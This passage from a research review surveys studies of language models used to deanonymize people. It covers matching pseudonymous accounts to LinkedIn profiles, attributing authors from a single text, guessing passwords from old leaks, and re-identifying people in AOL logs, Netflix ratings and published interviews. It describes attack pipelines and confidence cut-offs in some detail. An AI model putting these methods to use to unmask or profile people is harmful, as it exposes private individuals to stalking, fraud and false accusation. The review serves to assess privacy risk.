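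AutoProfiler's most impressive results involve public figures. With five of the models, the system described them well enough for GPT-4 to name 85% to 92%, and with the newer GPT-5 the share rose to 95%. These results are weak evidence about ordinary people, because the researchers told GPT-4 that the target was famous, which narrowed the candidates to people who appeared often in its training data. In a small trial on people who were not famous, the researchers chose the ten Reddit users whose profiles looked most identifying and entered the profiles' attributes into LinkedIn's search filters. This left fewer than five candidates for each user, and only one candidate for one of them.

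Du and colleagues also compared their system, AutoProfiler, with Staab's simpler method on SynthPAI, a set of invented users whose posts were written by language models. AutoProfiler was more accurate on every attribute and with every model. With GPT-4, it got 95.4% of occupations right, compared with 73.9% for the simpler method.

That advantage disappeared in an independent test. In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) ran both methods on SynthPAI with the same model, GPT-4o, and the same marking rules. Staab's method scored 88.7% and AutoProfiler 88.3%. They then tried both on 208 real Reddit histories, averaging 450 comments each, and checked only age and sex. AutoProfiler finished only 144. Among people for whom both methods gave an answer, Staab's method was right 94.8% of the time and AutoProfiler 82.2%. AutoProfiler, the more elaborate system, was supposed to help most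 with long histories, but it did worse on them. An attacker can apparently do this kind of profiling with just a capable model and the posts, without special software.

Khan's group built a third system that records which posts led to each conclusion. For a typical person, it cited about 3% of their comments. A model given only those comments got 51.9% of the answers right, compared with 7.5% when given the same number of random comments. Most of what people write reveals little about them, and the revealing comments may be years apart.

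Almost all of this evidence comes from posts that people knew were public. *SPARC* (2026), which introduces a collection of transcribed speech, notes that the main datasets cover only social media text. Nobody seems to have run a comparable test on leaked private messages, which would be hard to do ethically. People are probably less guarded in private, so a leaked chat history should reveal at least as much as ten years of forum comments.

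### From a name to a profile

A thief who has a named record can also use the name to find out more about the person. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much an LLM agent could find out about 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part. The agent began with each person's full name and employer, roughly what a conference registration list or a customer table might provide. It searched the web, read the promising pages, examined photographs and used each new fact to decide what to look for next.

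With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent collected an average of 96 facts about each person. People who checked them found 93% correct, leaving about seven false facts per person. Human experts given the same task found only about 15 facts each in a similar amount of time, but all were correct. With GPT-4.1, the agent found slightly more facts than with Gemini, but only 79% were correct, leaving about 21 false ones per person.

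Like wrong names, these errors matter less to a fraudster, who needs only three or four accurate facts, than to the people a false file could harm. The sample also favored the agent, because scientists leave unusually complete and orderly records online. Chen and colleagues describe it as a worst case.

Almost none of this information came from the models' memories. Without web search, the models tested either refused or produced facts that were nearly all wrong.

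Criminals can use such profiles for *spear phishing*, sending a fraudulent message tailored to one recipient. Carlini's group cites a 2024 experiment on human subjects by Fred Heiding and colleagues as evidence that models can already write successful phishing e-mails by themselves if they have enough information about the target. A leaked customer record is a good source of this information because a message that mentions a real order and the right delivery address is more believable.

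### Joining tables

Most large leaks are tables with an e-mail column, and database programs could always join such tables without a language model. A critic could therefore argue that people named in these leaks never had much practical obscurity to lose.

The objection holds for tidy tables, even when the records don't match exactly. Statisticians have worked since the 1960s on joining records that differ slightly, for example because someone has moved or a clerk has misspelled a name. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) compares two established programs of this kind, fastLink and Splink, with EnsembleLink, which uses language models. It reports *F1* scores, which combine precision and recall and are high only when both are high.

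| Test | fastLink | Splink | EnsembleLink |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Carolina voters who had changed address | 96.7% | 97.4% | 97.5% |
| The same, with 20% of records having no match | 95.6% | 95.3% | 96.1% |
| Record pairs from five subject areas | 78.4% | 81.5% | 86.0% |
| Harder versions of those pairs | 64.8% | 66.3% | 83.2% |

The models made almost no difference on the voter files. They helped when the records were less alike, and on the hardest pairs they were ahead by about 17 percentage points. A thief could therefore gain a good deal from using a model on a dozen untidy tables from different countries and decades, but nothing from using one on two neat customer tables.

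Untidy tables can record the same details differently. One might put the full name in a single column and give a birth date, while another splits the name in two, family name first, and gives only an age. A person can write rules to reconcile any two tables, but has to start again with the next pair. The best test of this comes from banks, which must check their customers against sanctions lists. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026) contains about 756,000 pairs of records from such lists, in many scripts and with differing columns, each labelled as a match or not. A rule-based matching program scored 91.3% on them, and language models scored between 98% and 99%.

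Names are still difficult to match across alphabets without other details. The Indian surname Chaudhary, for example, is also spelled Choudhary or Chowdhury. *Same Entity, Different Script* (2026) found that language models often failed to match the same name written in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, and in Latin letters. Converting the names automatically did not solve this, since the five conversion schemes produced the spelling on record for at most 4.5% of names. The sanctions records may have been easier because they often include a birth date or several spellings.

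Part of this weakness may be easy to fix. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (2026), summarizing research on Indian scripts, reports that models rated true pairs well above false ones even when their final answers were poor. Much of the trouble came from too high a rating threshold for declaring a match. Someone with a few known pairs could lower that threshold and recover many of the missed matches.

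The objection also leaves out the free text that somebody still has to read after two tables are joined. A customer table may have a column for delivery instructions or help desk notes, where a clerk has recorded that the customer is in hospital or has just left a husband. Nobody would read such notes across ten million rows, so they were as obscure as the Enron affair even though the customer's name was next to them. The results on mail and chat logs suggest that models can read such notes well, though none of these studies tested models on a stolen customer table.

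### Guessing passwords from old leaks

Password leaks are a special case because the secret is already in the table, and the attacker only needs to find which other accounts it opens. Credential stuffing exploits people who use the same password everywhere, and it needs no model. *Targeted Password Guessing Using k-Nearest Neighbors* (Li and Wang, 2026) cites research in which 20% to 59% of users reused passwords outright. Another 21% to 33% made small changes to an old password, which stops an attacker who tries only the stolen password but not one who can guess the change.

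Li and Wang trained a program on pairs of passwords that the same people had chosen for different sites. It learns how people alter their passwords, including changes that keep the idea but not the letters, such as swapping one animal for another. Given one leaked password, it guessed a different password belonging to the same person within 100 tries for 25.4% of ordinary users and 10.3% of security-conscious ones. Its success rate was on average about 18% higher, in relative terms, than those of the two best earlier programs. The program is a small network built for this one task, not a general language model, and researchers had been improving such programs since at least 2016, which suggests that much of the danger to people who tweak their passwords has little to do with chatbots.

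Larger models do improve password guessing when the attacker also knows personal details. In *Password Guessing Using Large Language Models*, Zou, An and Wang further trained openly available models such as Llama and Mistral on leaked passwords. Their system used details about a person to guess the passwords of 12.5% to 31.6% of ordinary users within 100 tries, depending on the dataset. Its success rate was 15% to 46% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best earlier method. A table of names and birth dates can therefore help someone break into accounts even if it contains no passwords, especially on sites that allow many attempts.

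An attacker who has stolen a site's scrambled password file can test millions of guesses on their own computer. In *PassGPT+*, Anand, Lakshmanan and Yari (2026) trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to generate such guesses, using passwords that leaked from the company RockYou in 2009. With 100 million guesses, the model found 22.5% of the RockYou passwords held back from training. Its success rate was 79% as high on passwords from a 2020 leak, none of which appeared in the RockYou data. People's password habits had changed so little in eleven years that the old leak was still useful for guessing passwords in the new one.

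Older software also remains competitive at guessing passwords. Hashcat, a standard program that applies handwritten rules to lists of common words, did slightly better than the language model when each made 100,000 guesses. The model did better from a million guesses onward, and at 10 million it found 5.7% of the passwords against Hashcat's 4.7%.

An attacker cannot get these results just by asking an ordinary chatbot for likely passwords. *When Intelligence Fails* (2025) found that models without special training guessed badly even when given a person's name, birth date and hobbies, although it tested only very small models. Zou and colleagues also consider general models poorly suited to the task without training on real passwords. This training is not much of an obstacle, since the leaks provide the data and Anand's group needed only 30 hours on one consumer graphics card.

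## Matching pseudonymous accounts in tests with known answers

Researchers must already know who is behind a pseudonymous account to measure how often a model identifies the right person, but pseudonymous users rarely reveal their identities. Lermen and colleagues found two ways around this problem for a large set of tests published in February 2026.

One way to get known answers was to start with accounts whose owners had identified themselves. Some users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, link from their public biography to their page on LinkedIn, the professional network. The team took such accounts, had a language model delete any detail that would lead a web search straight to the owner, and then tested whether models could still match the accounts to the LinkedIn pages.

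The other method was to split one account in two and treat the halves as if they belonged to different people. The team did this with Reddit histories, splitting some by forum and others by date. The correct match is then certain, even if the user never revealed a name. However, two halves of one account are probably more alike than a person's everyday and secret accounts.

### The four stages

The team's matching pipeline has four stages: extract, search, reason and calibrate. Ruth, an invented example, writes software for a ferry company in Tacoma, near Seattle. Her LinkedIn page lists that job, an earlier one at a hospital in Leeds and a degree in linguistics. She has posted on Hacker News under a pseudonym for eight years. An attacker who has seen her LinkedIn page wants to find her Hacker News account among tens of thousands.

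To *extract* the useful details, a language model reads each account's posts and writes a short biography. Ruth has never named her employer, but she has complained about scheduling software for passenger boats, compared the rain in Yorkshire with the rain in Washington State and corrected someone about vowel shifts. The biography combines these remarks. A model also summarizes her LinkedIn page.

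To *search*, the pipeline turns the biographies into embeddings and picks the 100 accounts closest to Ruth's LinkedIn summary. Her account can be among them even if she never used the word "ferry", because embeddings capture meaning. But it may rank only fortieth, behind the accounts of Seattle programmers whose biographies are more like her summary overall.

In the *reason* step, a cheap model reads the 100 biographies and picks the likeliest one, or none. Given two Seattle programmers with linguistics degrees, it might pass over the one who works for a bank and choose the one who complains about boats. A more capable and expensive model then compares that biography with Ruth's page. Checking only one candidate per target with this model keeps the cost down.

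To *calibrate*, the attacker chooses a cut-off for the confidence score the second model gives each match, and names only people whose matches score above it. If the cut-off is 0.95 and the score is 0.90, the attacker does not name Ruth. Lermen's team could use the known answers to see which cut-off gave 90% or 99% precision. A real attacker would have to test cut-offs on accounts whose owners they already knew.

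### From a name to an account

The team ran this pipeline on 987 LinkedIn profiles and a pool of about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. Every profile had a match in the pool. For comparison, the team adapted the Netflix method, which gives more weight to rarer facts.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Search alone | 26.3% | 4.4% |
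| Search and reasoning, low effort | 55.0% | 36.0% |
| Search and reasoning, high effort | 54.2% | 45.1% |

"Effort" means how long the second model works on a comparison before it answers. More effort made no real difference at 90% precision but helped considerably at 99%, where the model has to rule out people who merely resemble the target.

The gap between 0.1% and 45.1% probably exaggerates what language models add. The adapted Netflix method reduced each person to a checklist of 332 attributes, such as programming languages, cities and employers, so it would have dropped details such as Ruth's boats and vowel shifts before the matching began. The increase from 4.4% to 45.1% is more informative because both figures come from the same biographies and only the reasoning differs.

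A recall of 45.1% means about 445 correct names, and 99% precision means about four wrong ones. With so few errors, the true precision could easily be closer to 98%. The paper also gives a recall of 33.0% for what appears to be the same pool and precision, but does not explain the difference.

### From an account to a name

In a separate experiment, Lermen's group worked in the opposite direction and without the pipeline, giving an LLM agent an anonymized summary of a Hacker News account and having it search the web for the owner. Of 338 accounts, the agent identified 226 correctly and 25 incorrectly, and abstained on 86 (the published counts add up to 337). Its recall was 67% at 90% precision.

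The agent's 67% and the pipeline's 45.1% are not directly comparable, because the agent could pick anyone on the web while the pipeline had a fixed list of candidates. About 10% of the agent's identifications were wrong, compared with 1% of the pipeline's. The agent's result also depends partly on a commercial search engine whose workings the researchers could not examine, which is why they built the pipeline.

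The agent did less well on two small groups of Reddit users. It identified 13 of 25 academics and misidentified 5. Among 36 people who had asked for career advice, it identified 9 and misidentified 1. Once the team had removed the direct identifiers, many of the career posts contained only general remarks about software. The team also ran the agent on published interviews with scientists, for which nobody had a list of correct answers.

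### How much a person has to reveal

Lermen and colleagues tested how recall depends on the amount a person shares, using data about films, as in the Netflix attack. They took 9,781 Reddit users who had posted in 2024 both in the main film forum and in at least one of five smaller ones. They treated each user's posts in the main forum and posts in the smaller forums as if they came from two different people. A model turned the posts into film reviews with dates and ratings, usually guessing the rating from the tone. The pipeline then tried to match each user's two sets of reviews.

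At 90% precision, it found 3.1% of the users who had mentioned only one film in both places. Recall rose to 8.4% for users with two to four shared films, 23.2% for five to nine and 48.1% for ten or more. Overall recall was 8.5%, because nearly half of the users had just one shared film and only 241 had ten or more. That figure somewhat overstates recall, since the team had left out users with no shared films.

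A person who can't be identified from a short record can therefore still be identifiable from a long one. A leaked table with three facts per customer contains very little that a matching program can use, whereas a chat history may contain hundreds of clues.

Another experiment tested whether people remain recognizable over time. The team took the Reddit histories of 5,000 users, removed a year from the middle of each and tried to match the earlier part with the later part. The pool contained 10,000 later parts, half of them from other people. The pipeline matched 67.3% of users at 90% precision and 38.4% at 99%. A version of the Netflix method that compared which forums people had posted in matched 0.4% and 0.2% at the same precision levels. These users had written at least 100 comments on each side of the gap, so the result is weak evidence about people who post occasionally.

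For this test the team replaced the confidence scores with a tournament. A model compared two proposed matches at a time and chose the more plausible one, and after 15 rounds the results gave a ranking of all the matches. This raised recall at 99% precision from 20.3% to 38.4%. The tournament needs a large batch of targets, so it would suit someone with an entire leaked dataset but would be no use to a stalker looking for one person. On the film data, however, a tournament judged by a small model did worse than the confidence scores from a larger one.

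### Larger pools

Eighty-nine thousand accounts is a small pool compared with the membership of a large website. To estimate what would happen in bigger ones, Lermen's group ran the LinkedIn test on pools of six sizes. At 90% precision, recall was 82% among 100 accounts, 68.3% among 1,000, 63.2% among 10,000 and 55.2% among 89,000. The researchers fitted a straight line to the results:

$$\text{Recall (\%)} = 98.35 - 8.88\,\log_{10} N$$

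*N* is the number of accounts in the pool, so recall falls by about 9 percentage points with every tenfold increase. At 90% precision, the line gives a forecast recall of about 45% among a million accounts and 27% among 100 million. (The earlier 45% result was at 99% precision.) For the Reddit histories split by time, the forecast is about 35% among a million accounts.

The flyingpenguin blog post *AI Security Researchers Getting Better at Crying Wolf About Privacy* calls the projection to 100 million accounts speculative. A denser pool contains more near-matches, so the reasoning stage might start to fail much faster than the trend line suggests. The formula from Rocher and colleagues gives this worry some support, since it allows a technique to do well in small pools and then deteriorate quickly as they grow. But recall was not falling noticeably faster at the largest pool sizes that Lermen's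 team measured. The forecast for a million accounts extends the data about elevenfold and seems reasonable as a rough guess, while the forecast for 100 million extends it more than a thousandfold and is too uncertain to rely on.

### People who have no match

Every target in the LinkedIn tests had an account in the pool, but a real attacker's targets will usually include people who do not. Lermen and colleagues give a formula that takes these people into account:

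$$\text{Precision}=\frac{\pi T}{\pi T+\pi M+(1-\pi)F}$$

Here π is the base rate (the share of targets with a match), *T* is the recall, and *M* is the share of matchable people whom the attacker names wrongly. *F* is the share of people without a match whom the attacker names anyway. The top of the fraction counts correct names, and the bottom counts all names.

Suppose an attacker correctly names half of the matchable people (*T* = 0.5), misnames 3% of them (*M* = 0.03) and wrongly names 1% of the people who have no match (*F* = 0.01). If the attacker looks for 10,000 people, the outcome depends heavily on the base rate:

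| Base rate (π) | Correct names | Wrong names, person has a match | Wrong names, person has no match | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 300 | 0 | 94% |
| 0.1 | 500 | 30 | 90 | 81% |
| 0.01 | 50 | 3 | 99 | 33% |

The attacker is equally skilled in all three rows. When matches are rare, even a small *F* produces more wrong names than right ones, because it applies to almost everyone.

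The LinkedIn experiment could not measure *F* because everyone in it had a match. The Reddit experiment that split accounts by time could measure it, because the team added about 5,000 people who had no later half in the pool. The paper's boldest conclusion, based on this test, is that search and reasoning still find at least 9% of matchable people at 90% precision when only 1 target in 10,000 has a match.

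If π = 0.0001 and *T* = 0.09 in the formula, a million targets yield 9 correct names. For 90% precision, the attacker can make only one wrong match across those million targets, so *F* has to be about one in a million.

A test on 5,000 people cannot establish such a low rate. A single false match among them would make *F* 0.02% and reduce precision to about 4%. The 9% must therefore come from a cut-off so strict that it matched none of the 5,000, which sets *F* to zero in the calculation. The base rate then cancels out of the formula, so the paper's recall levels off at about 9% as matches become rarer, a result the team found surprising.

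But zero errors among 5,000 people is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.06%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, only about 1 name in 70 would be right when π = 0.0001. Appendix G of the paper derives the formula, but its text gives no margin of error for *F*. The main text warns that estimates vary widely when π is small, and gives this as one reason for not repeating the calculation with the tournament.

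Testing the claim properly would require about three million people without a match, and no false matches among them. The existing data can support 9% recall at 90% precision only at base rates of roughly 6% or higher. That range covers many realistic attacks, such as looking for a company's programmers on a site that many programmers use, but not a search through a national leak for the members of a small club.

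A later study, *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026), counted false matches directly. It tested whether a chatbot's provider could recognize people who talked to the chatbot through an intermediary that hid their names, using conversations they had held earlier under their own accounts. The researchers used real conversations and allowed the attack to wrongly claim a match for up to 10% of people the provider had never seen. Under that limit, the attack linked at least one conversation to the right person for up to about 10% of users of general chatbots. At those rates, if half of the hidden users were former customers, the provider would falsely recognize about as many strangers as it correctly recognized customers.

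The attack worked much better on people using AI to write software, identifying 50% to 75% of them. That group had only about 30 matchable users. They had many more conversations each and may have returned to the same projects. Pham and colleagues mainly compared embeddings and did not have a model reason about the candidates. In Lermen's LinkedIn test, adding that reasoning step raised recall tenfold at 99% precision, so a stronger attack on chat histories could well identify more people.

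### Careless users and false clues

Users who link their account to their LinkedIn page are not trying to hide. This is flyingpenguin's main complaint about the study, and a commenter on the Lermen group's online summary also wanted a test on people who were protecting their anonymity. Such users might avoid mentioning their town or job, and they would be harder to find even after a model had cleaned up everyone else's posts.

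Lermen and colleagues concede that their recall may be too high for this reason. They argue that the rate of wrong names should be similar for other accounts, because a well-calibrated attacker who finds too little evidence will not guess. The split Reddit accounts also partly reduce this concern, since the team did not choose them for having revealed their owners' names.

The objection is strong for whistleblowers and others who plan what they reveal, but weaker for leaked data. People generally do not expect strangers to read their searches or private chats, so they have less reason to be careful than someone posting on a public forum. The Hacker News users may therefore have been more guarded than the typical person in a leak.

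flyingpenguin also proposes a cheap defense. If users scatter a few false details through their posts, such as a wrong city or an invented job, the models should lose confidence in the true match. Lermen's team did not test this. *AgentDoxx* comes close, having replaced identifying details in interviews with plausible false ones. Average accuracy fell by half, but several models dismissed the contradictions as transcription errors and found the person anyway. In any case, nobody can add false clues to a copy of their data that has already leaked.

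### What the models already knew

The accounts in these tests may have been in the models' training data. If so, the models could have matched them partly from memory, and the results would not apply to private records that no model was trained on. flyingpenguin considers this a serious problem for the study's conclusions.

Lermen's group suspects that most training data includes Hacker News and Reddit but not LinkedIn profiles. The researchers also note that their models did better when they reasoned for longer, which they take as evidence that memory alone cannot explain the results. They argue that even if the models did rely on memory, the threat would be just as real for people whose posts are in the training data.

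*AgentDoxx* measures this more directly. Its 822 interviews are fictional, but each is based on public information about a real person who had taken questions on Reddit. The interviews were newly written, so they could not have been in the models' training data, though information about the people could have been. Without web search, three openly available models named 15% to 28% of the people from memory. The five best systems with web search, which included two of those three models, reached 47% to 48%. Memory therefore accounts for a substantial part of such results, but search adds a good deal.

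A model can identify someone in an old leak without searching only if its training data contained enough about them. Without a search, it is unlikely to identify someone who has written or done little in public, but a search may still find their LinkedIn page or a staff directory that lists them.

### Recognizing a writer from one text

Long before language models, researchers identified authors by measuring writing habits such as sentence length and the use of common words, a method called *stylometry*. Lermen's pipeline relies mainly on what people say, so a writer who never mentions a job or a town might escape it, but stylometry could still identify them.

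Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, measured a dozen features of news articles and gave the results to GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. When the model had to suggest 20 possible authors using its own knowledge and web search, the list included the right one for only 1.2% of articles. With a prepared database of journalists and samples of their work, the list included the right one for 78.1%. The hard part was evidently narrowing all possible authors to a short list, which is also the purpose of Lermen's search stage.

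Newer models can sometimes identify an author without a list of candidates. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked who wrote it. The models had no web access, no list of candidates and no other samples of the person's writing. The main test used 15,136 reviews of papers submitted to ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. The conference had never published the reviews or revealed who wrote which, so no model could have memorized the answers. One of the researchers had helped to run the conference, and only he handled the reviews.

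Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews. Claude Opus 5.5, released less than two months earlier, got 49% right, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an openly available model, got only 5%. Fable 5.2's accuracy rose to 76% when the researchers gave it a sample of 2,000 reviews and the conference's published list of most of its reviewers.

Fable 5.2 gave the right username 31% of the time for Reddit comments posted after its training data ended. A username is not a real name, but it leads to everything else the person has posted under it. Accuracy was 69% for people with more than 500 posts in the same forum over the previous year, 13% for those with 1 to 50, and 2% for those with none.

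Desai's group also asked the models to rate their familiarity with each person, given only a name or username. The ratings predicted who was at risk of being identified. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 76% of the ICML reviews by people it rated as very familiar and none of those by people it rated as unknown. Someone with unsigned texts and a list of suspects could use such ratings to decide which suspects to test.

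These results weaken one of the replies from Lermen's team about memory, because they show that improvement from longer reasoning is poor evidence that a model is not relying on memory. On Reddit accounts about which Fable 5.2 had memorized little, its accuracy rose from 8% to 38% when it reasoned for as long as possible. It had no outside information to reason about, so the longer reasoning must have helped it use what it had memorized.

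The models also used clues other than style. In one correct answer, Fable 5.2 combined a reviewer's remark about their own specialty with British spelling and slightly foreign phrasing. In a separate set of public reviews, it identified the reviewer in 80% of those that cited the reviewer's own work and 17% of the rest. To test how often a paper's topic alone could point to its authors, Desai and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 to name two researchers working on the topic of each of 34 new papers. It named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time when given a few keywords and 53% of the time when given the title and abstract. When given the full text and asked who had written it, the model named an author 76% of the time.

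Longer texts were also easier to attribute. Fable 5.2 named the right author for about 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000. A long private letter by a prolific public writer may therefore be recognizable, though a short note in a customer file probably isn't.

No independent team appears to have rerun Lermen's experiments. The group withheld its code and processed data to avoid helping attackers, so an exact repeat would be difficult. The closest independent support comes from *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution* (2026), by a different Zhang and Zhang. Like Lermen's method, theirs narrows a large pool by machine and then has a language model choose. It found texts by the same author in pools of tens of thousands far more often than chance, and did better than earlier methods on the Enron e-mails. A formal replication, *Reproduction and Replication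 of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment* (2026), concerns a 2012 study of ways to disguise one's writing style and does not test the newer results.

### Wrong names

When a matching program names the wrong person, that person tends to resemble the target. If the target is a programmer who works on boats near Seattle, the program may name another programmer who does the same. The resemblance makes the accusation believable, and the accused may struggle to prove that they didn't write something. Lermen's agent gave 25 wrong names in a test of 338 accounts. On a site with thousands of disputed posts, the same error rate would implicate hundreds of people.

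Lermen and colleagues address errors by focusing on attacks that rarely name the wrong person. An attacker can reduce mistakes by keeping only the answers a model is more confident in. In *AgentDoxx*, accepting only answers marked as high or very high confidence raised precision from between 18% and 45% to between 89% and 97% for the six strongest systems with web search. In Desai's tests on public texts, Fable 5.2 was right 87% of the time when it put its confidence at 25% or more. Repeating the question also helps. Over five runs on the Reddit comments, Fable 5.2 gave the same name every time for about a third of them, and roughly three-quarters of those names were right, compared with about 30% of its answers overall.

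Confidence scores do not carry over reliably from one situation to another. *AgentDoxx* reports that when DeepSeek-V4 Flash lost web search, the precision of its most confident answers fell from 99% to 55%. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, answers marked "very high" were right 97% of the time, and those marked "high" only 44%. This counts against the argument that an attacker's error rate will be the same on ordinary accounts as on the test accounts. An attacker who set a confidence cut-off using talkative Hacker News users could make many more mistakes on a sparse customer file without noticing.

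Someone who wants to punish an anonymous critic may act on the first plausible name without checking it. A malicious person could also fake the evidence. Desai and colleagues had Opus 5.5 write two Reddit comments in the style of each of 565 users, given only the username and the forum. When the model knew a user well and could already recognize them from their real comments, it attributed at least one of the two fakes to that user 45% of the time. The researchers did not test whether the fakes would fool human readers, but anyone who treats a model's attribution as proof could blame a person for words that a model wrote.

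## Re-identifying people in real released records

Accounts with known owners make good tests, but their owners were not relying on anonymity. Some researchers have instead used models to try to re-identify people in records that an organization released without names. These studies are more realistic, but their results are less certain because the researchers usually have no list of correct answers.

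### AOL's search logs

In August 2006 AOL published about 20 million searches that roughly 650,000 people had made over three months. The company intended them for researchers and had replaced each account name with a number, but all of a person's searches kept the same number. Within days, two reporters at The New York Times traced one number to a widow in Georgia. She had looked up landscapers in her town, homes sold in her neighborhood and several people with her surname, and she confirmed that the searches were hers. AOL took the files down, but people had already copied them, and the copies still circulate.

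In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues gave the reporters' task to an LLM agent. They kept only histories with more than 200 searches and some sign of where the user lived. A model then discarded any history containing the full name of a private person who could plausibly be the user, a rule that might have excluded the widow. From the rest, the team chose 40 histories with repeated searches about the same places, jobs, institutions or unusual interests. They gave a Gemini model with web search these histories and no other information about the users. The team confirmed 10 of the resulting identifications.

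The successful cases relied on a few kinds of clue. Some users had searched for details of a business, such as its web domain or license, that matched a public register. Others had revealed a profession and an institution that together fitted many people until the agent added a distinctive local detail. A third group had searched for an unusual project title, a competition or a personal milestone that also appeared in public records.

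The team picked 40 histories that were rich in clues, a tiny and unusual part of the AOL data, so ten out of 40 is not a success rate for the whole release. The average user in the release made about 30 searches, far below the team's minimum of 200. The team reports that about 1.6 million histories met the first two conditions, but this cannot be a count of people, since the release covered only about 650,000. At 200 searches each, 1.6 million histories would contain 320 million searches, 16 times as many as AOL published. The figure may be a count of searches.

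### Confirming a match without known answers

The reporters could ask the widow whether they had found the right person. Ko and colleagues instead counted a case only if the agent named one specific person and they could verify by hand that public information about that person fitted the search history.

Such a match is more convincing when more independent clues fit. Suppose three clues each apply to one American adult in 100. If the clues are unrelated, about 270 adults fit all three, so a match means little. With five such clues, there is only about a 3% chance that anyone else in the country fits them all. But clues in a search log are often related. Someone who looks up nursing licenses is also likely to look up hospital parking, so the second clue adds less evidence than an unrelated one would.

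The check also needs clues that the agent did not use to find the person. If the agent searched for nurses in a town, the fact that the person it found is a nurse there does not confirm the match. Ko's group published no details of the individual matches, which protects those people but prevents outsiders from judging how strong the evidence was. The paper also reports only the confirmed matches. The agent may have given wrong names for some of the other 30 histories, so its precision is unknown.

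Even so, the agent identified ten people, more than journalists are known to have found in the AOL data, without a program written for the purpose. Most people in the logs had apparently remained anonymous for 20 years because nobody had made the effort to look for them. Linking a log to a name reveals any searches that person made about illness, debt or divorce.

### The Netflix attack again

Ko and colleagues also repeated the Netflix attack, where they could create known answers from the data itself. They drew 1,000 subscribers at random and gave the attacker two, four, six or eight of each subscriber's films. About half the ratings were off by one star, and the dates could be off by up to three weeks. They repeated the experiment with three random draws.

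The old method used Narayanan and Shmatikov's scoring program. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 received plain instructions to compare films, ratings and dates. The models could write and run their own programs but had no access to the web. The table gives the share of subscribers that each method matched correctly. The old method has a range because the team tried two settings.

| Films known | Old method | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
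|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56.0–60.2% | 79.2% | 53.3% |
| 4 | 90.5–91.8% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
| 6 | 96.7–97.1% | 97.4% | 93.1% |
| 8 | 98.3–98.8% | 99.0% | 97.3% |

The paper's headline comparison, with two known films, is 79.2% for GPT-5 against 56.0% for the old method. To get 56.0%, the old method allowed dates to differ by only two weeks, although the test moved some of them by three. A fairer comparison allows three weeks, which raises the old method to 60.2%, still 19 points below GPT-5.

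The scoring may account for some of that lead. Every target was in the pool and the team counted only correct matches, so a wrong guess carried no penalty. The old method gives no answer when its two best candidates are too close. Claude 4.5 seems to have lost points in a similar way, since it often left several candidates unresolved where GPT-5 chose one based on small differences in dates and ratings. Claude's results with two films also varied widely between the three draws. If many of the targets had been missing from the pool, as in a real attack, leaving candidates unresolved might have been an advantage.

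The full Netflix dataset had about 480 times as many subscribers as the pool of 1,000 in this test. If one subscriber in 50 has rated both of the known films, the pool contains about 20 such people and the full dataset about 9,600. GPT-5 would therefore probably score far below its 79.2% on the full data.

With eight films, the old method was already almost perfect, so a model had little room to improve on it. But a model reduces the skill an attacker needs. Narayanan and Shmatikov had to devise a formula and write a program, whereas someone using GPT-5 only has to describe the task. The models' training data probably included descriptions of this famous attack, but that would help a real attacker just as much.

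### Anthropic's interviews with scientists

Several teams have tried to identify people in the interviews that Anthropic published in December 2025. An AI interviewer asked each of the 125 scientists to describe a recent project from the first idea to the final output, then asked follow-up questions. Anthropic redacted some details, but an unusual method or research question can still be enough to find the published paper, which lists its authors.

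Li had a model pick out the 24 interviews that mentioned a publication. An LLM agent then searched the web for papers that fitted each project, rated every candidate and explained what did and did not match. Li repeated the search until no new paper earned the top rating. Seven interviews had a top-rated match, and Li checked each against its paper by hand, comparing methods, results, timeline and team composition. Six of the matches passed this check. For the seventh, the agent had found earlier papers by what looked like the right group, but the project itself was probably still under review.

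Finding the paper does not always identify the speaker, since a paper may have many authors. Some of Li's six matches were theses or dissertations, which have only one author. For the others, the match may only have narrowed the speaker down to a group of co-authors.

Lermen and colleagues chose 33 interviews in which scientists talked about past research, and their agent proposed a name for 11 of them. The team accepted nine names and rejected two because the interview contradicted the person's academic profile. That is a precision of 82%, but with only 11 names the true figure could be from about 48% to 98%. The agent refused or abstained on the other 22 interviews. The paper does not give separate counts for refusals and abstentions, so the agent may have been able to identify some of those scientists but declined to.

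Ko and colleagues confirmed six matches. Their agent used descriptions of research methods to find possible papers, then ruled out people who worked on the right topic but had the wrong role or timeline. In one case, it found a public profile with a statement of research philosophy nearly identical to one in the interview.

All three teams kept the identities secret, so nobody knows how much their lists overlap. If every match is correct, the lists together cover between 9 and 21 of the 125 scientists (7% to 17%).

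### All 1,250 interviews

In *AgentDoxx*, Li and a colleague, Jianing Wen, extended the search to the whole collection, which consists mostly of interviews with people in ordinary jobs. They used GPT-5.4-mini, a small model. The first pass produced confident matches for 124 interviews, but 60 of these were only to Anthropic's own dataset, which the model had found online. Three more were to businesses, and the remaining 61 were to people. A second attempt at the 60 produced matches to another 11 people.

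Wen and Li then repeated the search up to four times for each of these 72 interviews. They kept a name only if it came up in at least three runs, with high confidence in at least two. Forty-two names passed. A second method, which split the task into steps that never mentioned identifying anyone, added one more, for a total of 43 people, or 3.4% of the collection.

| Study | Interviews searched | Matches accepted | Names or papers rejected |
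|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 scientists | 6 | 1 |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 scientists | 9 | 2 |
| Ko and colleagues | Scientists, number not stated | 6 | Not stated |
| *AgentDoxx* | All 1,250 | 43 | 30 |

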